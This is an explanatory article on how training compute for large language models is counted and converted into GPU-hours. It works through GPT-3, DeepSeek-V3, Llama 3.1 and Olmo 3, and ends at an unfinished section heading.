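# Training compute for large language models: GPU-hours, distributed training and what the scale implies

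## What happens in a training run, and the units used to measure it

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. OpenAI built it and described it in 2020, publishing figures that developers of newer models often keep private. The model has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text. A token is the unit in which a model takes in text, and *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that one token is about three-quarters of an English word. By that rule, the run covered about 225 billion words. That total includes repeated text, since Wikipedia went through the model 3.4 times. Less than half of the filtered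 web pages were used at all.

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 additions and multiplications (314 followed by 21 zeros), as estimated in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model. This total is the model's training compute. Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Across fourteen models, from 100,000 parameters up to GPT-3, Brown and colleagues found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. Training compute is also measurable, since an outsider can estimate it either from a model's size and training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, describes both methods in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

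### One training step

A training run repeats one short procedure, called a training step. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens, packing several short documents into one sequence where necessary, and used a batch of about 3.2 million tokens in each step. Avesani and colleagues count about 125,000 tokens in Dante's *Divine Comedy*, so one batch would hold about 26 copies of the poem.

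The batch first goes through the model from input to output, which is called the forward pass. Each token becomes a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), and the lists go through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer multiplies the lists by tables of parameters and mixes in information from earlier tokens. For every position in every sequence, the model then outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The text already contains the actual next token, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

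If the text is the first line of Longfellow's translation of the *Divine Comedy*, "Midway upon the journey of our life", a half-trained model might give "life" a probability of 0.2 after "our". The loss for that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, here 1.61. A probability of 0.9 would have given a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 1 would have given zero. The average loss over the whole batch measures how badly the model predicts.

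The backward pass then computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone changed slightly. The standard method, backpropagation, computes the whole list in one sweep from the last layer to the first, reusing at each layer the results from the layer after it. The sweep takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. One could also find the gradient by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the forward pass, but GPT-3 would need 175 billion reruns for every step, which would make training a model of its size infeasible.

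A batch is usually too big for the hardware to process at once, so the software splits it into mini-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the parameters only after the last one. Avesani and colleagues trained a small model of about 128 million parameters on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The GPU could fit 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, so a batch of 524,288 tokens took 16 rounds for each update.

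The update is the job of the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into new parameter values. In its simplest form:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each parameter moves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with a refinement called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter moves steadily when its gradient keeps the same sign and hardly moves when the sign keeps changing. GPT-3's learning rate peaked at 0.00006 and fell to a tenth of that over the first 260 billion tokens.

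The procedure then repeats with the next batch and the slightly changed model. Dividing 300 billion tokens by 3.2 million per batch gives about 94,000 steps. The real number was somewhat higher because OpenAI began with batches of 32,000 tokens and enlarged them over the first several billion tokens.

Training takes many steps because a gradient only describes the effect of a small change to the current parameters, so each step has to be short. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. A batch is a sample of the text, and its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole corpus. Enlarging the batch reduces the noise, but once the estimate is good enough, most of the extra tokens in that step are wasted. Brown and colleagues measured this noise during training and used it to choose their batch sizes. Typical runs now use between one and ten million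 tokens per step, according to Avesani and colleagues. The steps also have to happen in order, since each one starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so adding machines can speed up a step but cannot run several steps at once.

### Why the work runs on many GPUs

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one table of numbers by another. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) cites a figure of over 90 per cent for the share of operations that take place in matrix multiplication layers in a model with 30 billion parameters. Each matrix multiplication breaks down into a huge number of small multiply-and-add operations that do not depend on one another, so a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed for drawing images, can do thousands of them at once. Google's tensor processing units do the same job.

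A single GPU is too slow and has too little memory to train a large language model. Avesani and colleagues estimate that one GPU would need more than three years to put a trillion tokens through a model of 1.3 billion parameters, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. A model of 100 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes to store at two bytes per parameter, and training needs several times that amount in addition for gradients, the optimiser's averages and intermediate results. OpenAI therefore split GPT-3 across many of Nvidia's V100 GPUs, in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

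### FLOP, FLOP/s and GPU-hours

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Matrix multiplication is built from multiply-and-add steps, each of which chip makers count as two FLOP. Some authors count each step as one, which halves the total. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, this difference causes the most common factor-of-two discrepancy between papers.

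FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a unit of speed, related to FLOP as kilometres per hour are to kilometres. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used training chip, at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A chip works faster on shorter numbers, so a rated speed means little without the number format.

Large totals are awkward to write in FLOP, so researchers have sometimes used the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. It is a total amount of computation, as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

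A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for three hours make 24. It measures chip time, which is what a developer rents, and the amount of arithmetic done in that time depends on the chip. An H100 at its peak would do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, and a real run gets only a fraction of that. Earlier chips were slower, and the GPUs in the research papers that Epoch AI surveyed had an average peak speed, for 16-bit numbers, of 9.43 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2015 and 3.66 × 10^14 in 2021. At those speeds, a GPU could do nearly forty times as much arithmetic in an hour in 2021 as in 2015, so a GPU-hour figure means very little without the name of the chip.

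The abbreviation "FLOPs" causes confusion because people use it for both totals and speeds. Brown and colleagues write "flops" for a total, while much of computer engineering uses "FLOPS" for a speed. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs*, a reader quoted a chat message that compared the human brain's "10^16 flops" with GPT-3's "10^23 flops" and concluded that the training had taken ten million times more than the brain uses. The brain figure (itself a rough guess) is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is a total, so dividing the total by the speed gives a length of time, ten million seconds or about 116 days of a brain at work. The post recommends FLOP for totals and FLOP/s for speeds.

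The word "compute" on its own is even less precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses it to mean chips, software and infrastructure together, but notes that it can also mean the hardware alone or a processor's speed. "Training compute" has a narrower meaning than any of these because it is the number of operations already performed.

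### Pretraining, post-training and the final run

OpenAI's training on those 300 billion tokens is now called pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text of every kind. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any passage it receives but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. At today's leading developers, this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, more than 300 times GPT-3's total, according to a law firm's summary of the same report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

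Post-training is everything developers then do to shape the base model's behaviour and skill. One method, supervised fine-tuning, repeats the ordinary training step on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In another, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grading process scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

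OpenAI did no fine-tuning for the 2020 paper, so the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP cover only pretraining. For years, leaving out post-training made little difference because it added little compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls it only moderately compute-intensive. But for some recent models, counting only pretraining would miss most of the operations. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base, after a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85 per cent of the compute. The balance may well be different for a developer that pretrains a very large model of its own, since Cursor makes specialised coding models and built Composer 2.5 on a base that another company,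 Moonshot, had already pretrained.

A total therefore needs a boundary, and the usual one is the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, defines the final run's compute as what went into training the released model, including pretraining and post-training. This excludes smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, tests of ideas that did not work out and models that the company never released. For example, OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the full model, partly to check that performance improved predictably with size. According to a table in the GPT-3 paper, the smaller versions took about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total. That is a seventh of the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP reported for the full model, which does not include them.

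The final run is also the most expensive to repeat. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left passages from their test questions in the training data, but decided that retraining would cost too much. They reported the overlap and left several of the affected tests out of the paper.

The share of compute used outside final training runs varies by company, and few companies disclose enough to calculate it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese developers, which had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the estimates are 22.6 per cent (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai). These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded from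 the final runs, and the compute figure for those models is partly a guess. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending, because failed jobs and waiting between trials leave GPUs idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

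## Counting the operations a run needs

The total for GPT-3 comes from a short multiplication. For an ordinary language model, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers often shorten this to 6ND, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens.

### Where the six comes from

The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. At each layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss would change with the layer's parameters and how it would change with the layer's inputs. The second result is needed for the same calculations at the layer before. Epoch AI estimates that each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token, and the two passes together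 take about six.

Updating the parameters adds almost nothing to the run's total, because the optimiser runs once per batch and not once per token. GPT-3's optimiser updated 175 billion parameters about 94,000 times. Even at 20 operations per parameter per update, that comes to 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about a millionth of the total.

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues apply the formula with GPT-3's more exact size of 174.6 billion parameters:

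6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

This equals their 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The same calculation works for other models of the period. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 325 billion tokens, it gives 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That figure almost certainly comes from the same multiplication, so the match doesn't independently confirm the formula.

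### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out part of attention, the operation that mixes information from earlier tokens into each new one. The model sets the mixture by comparing every token with the ones before it. A count based on parameters does not include these comparisons because they use no parameters of their own. Brown and colleagues left attention out because it typically took less than 10 per cent of the compute in the models they were comparing.

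*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a formula for the forward pass that includes the comparisons:

operations per token = 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × sequence length × width

For a model with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a width of 12,288, which is how many numbers represent each token), the second term, for attention, adds 4.8 billion operations to 349 billion, or 1.4 per cent. For the smallest version of GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, it adds about 15 per cent. The percentage is higher for small models because a layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, while the attention term grows only in proportion to the width.

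The attention term also grows with sequence length. If GPT-3 had trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens, attention would have added nearly 90 per cent by this count. Modern models handle texts of that length and longer, so some developers have redesigned attention to need less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such design for models that can take in a million tokens at once. It compresses the record of earlier tokens before making the comparisons.

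Researchers also disagree about how to count the comparisons. A language model does not compare a token with later ones, so half of the table of token pairs is blank. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that some widely used formulas count the blank half anyway.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula needs a bigger correction for mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now build. Some layers of these models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small routing calculation scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. In DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024), each token goes through eight of these experts and one more that all tokens share. The other experts add no operations for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. In a dense model, such as GPT-3, every parameter is active for every token.

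DeepSeek published the numbers for its model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as many operations as training GPT-3. It activates about a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but it trained on 49 times as many tokens. Putting all 671 billion of its parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the correct figure.

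| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 174.6 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

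A model's advertised parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, plots total parameters against forward-pass operations for the major models. Dense models lie close to the line of two operations per parameter, while mixture-of-experts models fall far below it.

### Counting from the hardware

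If a developer reports its chips and not its tokens, the total comes from a different formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, works through the example of Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote that the largest version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning days of work by one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30 per cent:

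2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI had not disclosed the number format or the utilisation, so half of the inputs are guesses. Epoch AI says that not knowing the format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical model that trained on a single V100 for a week.

Utilisation is below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical range for large distributed runs, though its earlier guide cites 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for LaMDA, a Google language model.

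### Where the two methods disagree

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek also reported its chip time. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At peak speed, the chips would have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, they would have done between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24, a range that includes the design-based figure of 3.3 × 10^24.

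DeepSeek's engineers later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with the 222 billion obtained by multiplying 37 billion by six. They measured utilisation at 38.94 per cent when they counted only the half of the attention table that the model needs, and 43.73 per cent when they counted all of it. The first figure matches the 250 billion operations per token, and the second would imply about 280 billion. Each half of the table therefore accounts for roughly 30 billion operations per token, which explains nearly all of the gap between 222 and 250 billion. The total for the same run is 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether the count includes none, half or all of the attention table.

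Using a run's measured utilisation does not make the hardware method independent of the operation count. Engineers calculate utilisation by counting the model's operations and dividing by the number the chips could have done in the same time, so any choice they make in the count carries over into the hardware estimate. Only a utilisation figure from other runs gives a separate check, and that figure is a guess.

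Estimates also differ depending on which number format's speed they use. DeepSeek-V3 did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 1,513 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Using that speed with the same utilisation would raise the estimate by half. Zhao and colleagues calculated their utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so their percentages apply only to the 16-bit speed.

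For the few models on which Epoch AI could try both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is hard to estimate.

### When the developer publishes nothing

Many leading developers publish neither token counts nor chip time, so outsiders estimate compute from other evidence. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models draws on several kinds. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP Inflection had reported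 for the model's weaker predecessor, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to match the older model.

Without such clues, training compute can be estimated from test scores. Epoch AI collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark (a standard test), fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. It uses each curve to find the compute that would usually produce the undisclosed model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the compute of models for which it was known and estimating it in the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations against a true 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure, probably because an efficient design scores as well as a less efficient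 one that used far more compute.

The same problem affects any model newer than those used to fit the curves, because training methods improve and reaching the same score takes less compute each year. Epoch AI therefore did not use scores for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Those steps raise their scores, so the scores no longer reflect training compute in the same way.

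Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The labels correspond to 90 per cent intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has an interval from about 3 × 10^23, which is GPT-3's total, to about 3 × 10^26. In the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI judged that 33 models had reached 10^25 FLOP and could not confidently rule out that another 22 had done so.

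### What belongs in the total

All the totals so far cover pretraining or don't make clear which stages of training they include. According to Epoch AI, one reason to count only the final run is that developers seldom report the compute they used on earlier versions. If a company starts from an existing base model, Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to train the base. This matters for OpenAI, which used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. A total of a company's spending should include a shared base only once, as Denain and Wu's does.

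Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula, with the fine-tuning tokens multiplied by the number of times the model goes through them. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the operations for generating the answers, running them through a fixed reference copy of the model, and training on them. The first two steps are forward passes, which each take two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six. An answer token therefore takes about ten operations per parameter, compared with six for a pretraining token.

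The AI developer Ai2 has published unusually full records for its Olmo 3 models, which allow a comparison of the training phases. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that the 32-billion-parameter version processed 6 trillion tokens in pretraining, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning for its reasoning variant used 18.7 billion training tokens. At ten operations per parameter for each token, that is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or half a per cent of the pretraining figure. The true number may be somewhat higher if the model also generated answers that it never trained on. In GPU-hours, however, reinforcement learning came to 9 per cent of pretraining (95,900 hours against 1.05 million).

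The two shares differ because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. A model generates its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, and the GPUs that did the training were idle about 75 per cent of the time, waiting for answers. The figures above imply about 2 per cent utilisation for Olmo's reinforcement learning and 31 per cent for its pretraining. Denain and Wu's appendix uses similar values, 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. A claim about post-training's share of compute is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies FLOP or GPU-hours.

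By either measure, post-training's share varies widely between developers. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2 per cent. In 2025, Epoch AI found that reasoning training typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, as the news site The Decoder reported, while the largest runs, such as that for xAI's Grok 3, exceeded 10^26. At that ratio, a developer could have increased its reasoning training a hundredfold before doubling its total compute. Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning since then, and the share reached 85 per cent for Cursor's Composer 2.5, which was built on another company's base model. The largest developers have published no comparable figure for 2026, so outsiders can't tell where they fall in this range.

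It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, but the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training do not appear to include the work of producing R1. For Olmo 3, Ai2 spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating data on the Frontier supercomputer, more than three times the 1.5 million hours of the final runs. Each Frontier hour was on half of a two-part AMD chip, so Morrison and colleagues report these hours separately from the H100 hours. Leaving generation out makes sense if synthetic data is an input like web text. The argument for including it is that a developer could otherwise lower its total by moving work from the training run to the model that writes the data.

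Most of the remaining compute goes into experiments and abandoned runs. DeepSeek states that its 2.788 million hours exclude earlier research and trial runs. Ai2 counted them for Olmo 3, leaving out the data generation on Frontier:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Later pretraining on selected data, and data-mixing tests | 2.48 million | 0.06 million | 97.5% |
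| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 0.02 million | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 0.07 million | 0.002 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 0.12 million | 91.8% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

Counting only the final runs would understate the compute behind these models more than fivefold. The compute for the final run and its post-training is the better figure for comparing models, because a competitor with the same recipe would have to repeat that work. A budget for developing a model from scratch has to include the rest, and lawmakers who set a compute threshold have to decide whether to count it too.

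## Converting operations into GPU-hours and days

Dividing a run's operations by the number that one chip completes in an hour gives the chip time the run needs:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

The 3,600 turns seconds into hours. The length of the run then depends on how many chips share the work:

days = GPU-hours ÷ (number of chips × 24)

OpenAI published the number of operations used to train GPT-3 and the type of chip, but not the number of chips, the length of the run or the utilisation. Outsiders had to assume a speed for each chip, and their estimates range from 0.67 million to 3.55 million GPU-hours.

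### Why the figures for GPT-3 differ

*Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on a tool that tracks the energy use of training, gives the lowest figure, 27,956 GPU-days or about 671,000 GPU-hours. It assumes that every chip ran at the full rated speed of the fastest V100, 130 × 10^12 FLOP/s. No large training run gets close to its chips' rated speed, so this figure is a lower bound.

In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 post for the GPU rental company Lambda, Li assumed that a V100 runs at 28 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so a single one would need 355 years, or about 3.1 million hours, to train GPT-3. Li called this the chip's theoretical speed, but it covers only the general-purpose circuits. The V100 also has tensor cores, which only do matrix multiplication and raise the peak to between 112 and 130 × 10^12 FLOP/s, depending on the version. Li left them out because they had sped up real programs by much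 less than they raised the peak.

The assumption turned out to be close. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, needed GPT-3's chip time to estimate its energy use, and OpenAI told them that each V100 had averaged 24.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (24.6 × 10^12 × 3,600) = 3.55 million GPU-hours

This is about 20 per cent of the usual V100 peak of 125 × 10^12 operations per second. It is the best available figure because it is based on a measured speed.

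The same paper is the source of the common statement that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs in 14.8 days. The 10,000 comes from an Nvidia press release, which Patterson and colleagues took as a suggestion of the cluster's size. They calculated the 14.8 days by dividing the chip time of 3.55 million GPU-hours, which is based on a measurement, by this assumed number of GPUs. They explained that the assumption didn't affect their energy estimate, because two weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 GPUs use the same chip time.

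Training GPT-3 on H100s at 35 per cent utilisation would take about 252,000 GPU-hours, a fourteenth of the V100 figure. The H100's peak speed is about eight times the V100's, and the rest of the gain comes from assuming 35 per cent utilisation instead of 20. A 2026 estimate would naturally use Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has come to account for most new spending on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The GB200 version peaks at about 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

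| Chip and assumption | FLOP/s achieved per chip | GPU-hours for GPT-3 | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 at full peak speed (Carbontracker) | 130 × 10^12 | 0.67 million | 2.8 days |
| V100 without tensor cores (Li) | 28 × 10^12 | 3.1 million | 13 days |
| V100 as OpenAI measured it (Patterson and colleagues) | 24.6 × 10^12 | 3.55 million | 14.8 days |
| H100 at 35 per cent | 346 × 10^12 | 0.25 million | 25 hours |
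| Blackwell GB200 at 35 per cent | 875 × 10^12 | 0.10 million | 10 hours |

### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

Besides spending time waiting for data, chips do some arithmetic that the operation count leaves out. When memory is short, for example, training software can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, but the formula counts those operations only once.

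Engineers measure utilisation by timing a training step. In Nvidia's benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, one step processes 252 sequences at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP each. An example run took 12.8 seconds per step, so the cluster was doing 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is the peak speed of 432 H100s, so if the cluster had 1,000 of them, its utilisation would be 43 per cent.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilisation for each stage of Meta's real run. On 8,192 H100s, it was 43 per cent. Meta then doubled the number of chips but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each group of chips had half as much to compute between exchanges with the others, and utilisation fell to 41 per cent. In a later stage with sequences of 131,072 tokens, it fell to 38 per cent. Other large runs have had similar or somewhat lower utilisation. Nvidia reached 41 to 42 per cent with its Nemotron-4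 340B on up to 6,144 H100s, according to notes in Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. Patterson and colleagues measured 28 to 39 per cent of peak for four Google models on Google's own chips.

These percentages apply only while a run is training. GPU-hour totals usually also include stoppages and restarts, so average utilisation over a whole run is lower. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At 38 to 43 per cent utilisation, Meta's operation count of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken only 25 to 28 million hours. Over the full 30.84 million hours, utilisation averaged 35 per cent, which is a reasonable default for pretraining on H100s.

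### What the number format changes

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip, and the memory can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones.

A 16-bit number holds only a few significant digits, so small rounding errors can build up when a program adds thousands of these numbers. Meta found several such problems by comparing the loss between different ways of splitting Llama 3 across its GPUs. It fixed them partly by adding up gradients in 32-bit, while the chips did most other arithmetic in 16-bit.

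As with DeepSeek-V3, the utilisation figures for Llama 3 apply only to the 16-bit peak. Llama 3's training ran at 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, which is about 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak but only 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

### GPU-hours for larger models

The table below uses published figures where they exist. OpenAI has not released figures for GPT-4, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data examined by SemiAnalysis suggest a run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The figures for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, come from a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The last column divides the operation count by what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. For DeepSeek-V3, this column covers only pretraining, which took 2.66 million of the 2.79 million GPU-hours.

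| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | GPU-hours | Length of run | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | V100, number unpublished | 3.55 million | unpublished | 20% |
| GPT-4 (estimates) | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 25,000 A100 | 54–60 million | 90–100 days | 31–35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | up to 16,384 H100 | 30.8 million | at least 78 days | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800 | 2.79 million | 57 days | 35% |
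| Apertus-70B | about 6.3 × 10^24 | 4,096 H200 | about 6 million | about 61 days | about 30% |
| Grok 4 (estimates) | about 5 × 10^26 | mostly H100 | 246 million H100-hours | unpublished | 57% |

Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many GPU-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, and nearly all of the difference comes from how many parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion. The two runs had the same utilisation on chips with the same peak speed, and they used similar amounts of text (15.6 trillion tokens for Llama and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek).

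DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours fit the operation count, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict a similar figure of about 2.5 million GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some observers doubted DeepSeek had needed so little chip time. The agreement doesn't prove that DeepSeek's report is accurate, but it means that the low figure needs no special explanation.

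Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a much higher implied utilisation than every other model in the table. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, and its research summary puts the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 57 per cent. At 35 per cent, the same number of operations would take about 400 million H100-hours. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI, so the estimate of chip time could easily be off by that much.

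Sometimes a developer publishes the GPU-hours but not the number of tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters, took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 35 per cent utilisation, that would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to pretrain the model on 87 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The true utilisation for gpt-oss-120b was therefore probably well below 35 per cent, perhaps because the hours include a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

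Developers also arrive at GPU-hour figures in different ways. The Chinese company MiniMax reported about 258,048 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which is exactly 512 chips multiplied by three weeks. Ai2 reported calendar time for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives about 56 days on 1,024 H100s from the start of training to the evaluation of the reasoning model. This comes to 1.38 million GPU-hours, close to the 1.49 million that Morrison and colleagues counted for the final runs. Calendar time also includes delays that an operation count leaves out. For example, Ai2's final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, at least one of which was lost to unstable machines.

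### The chip time behind 10^26 FLOP

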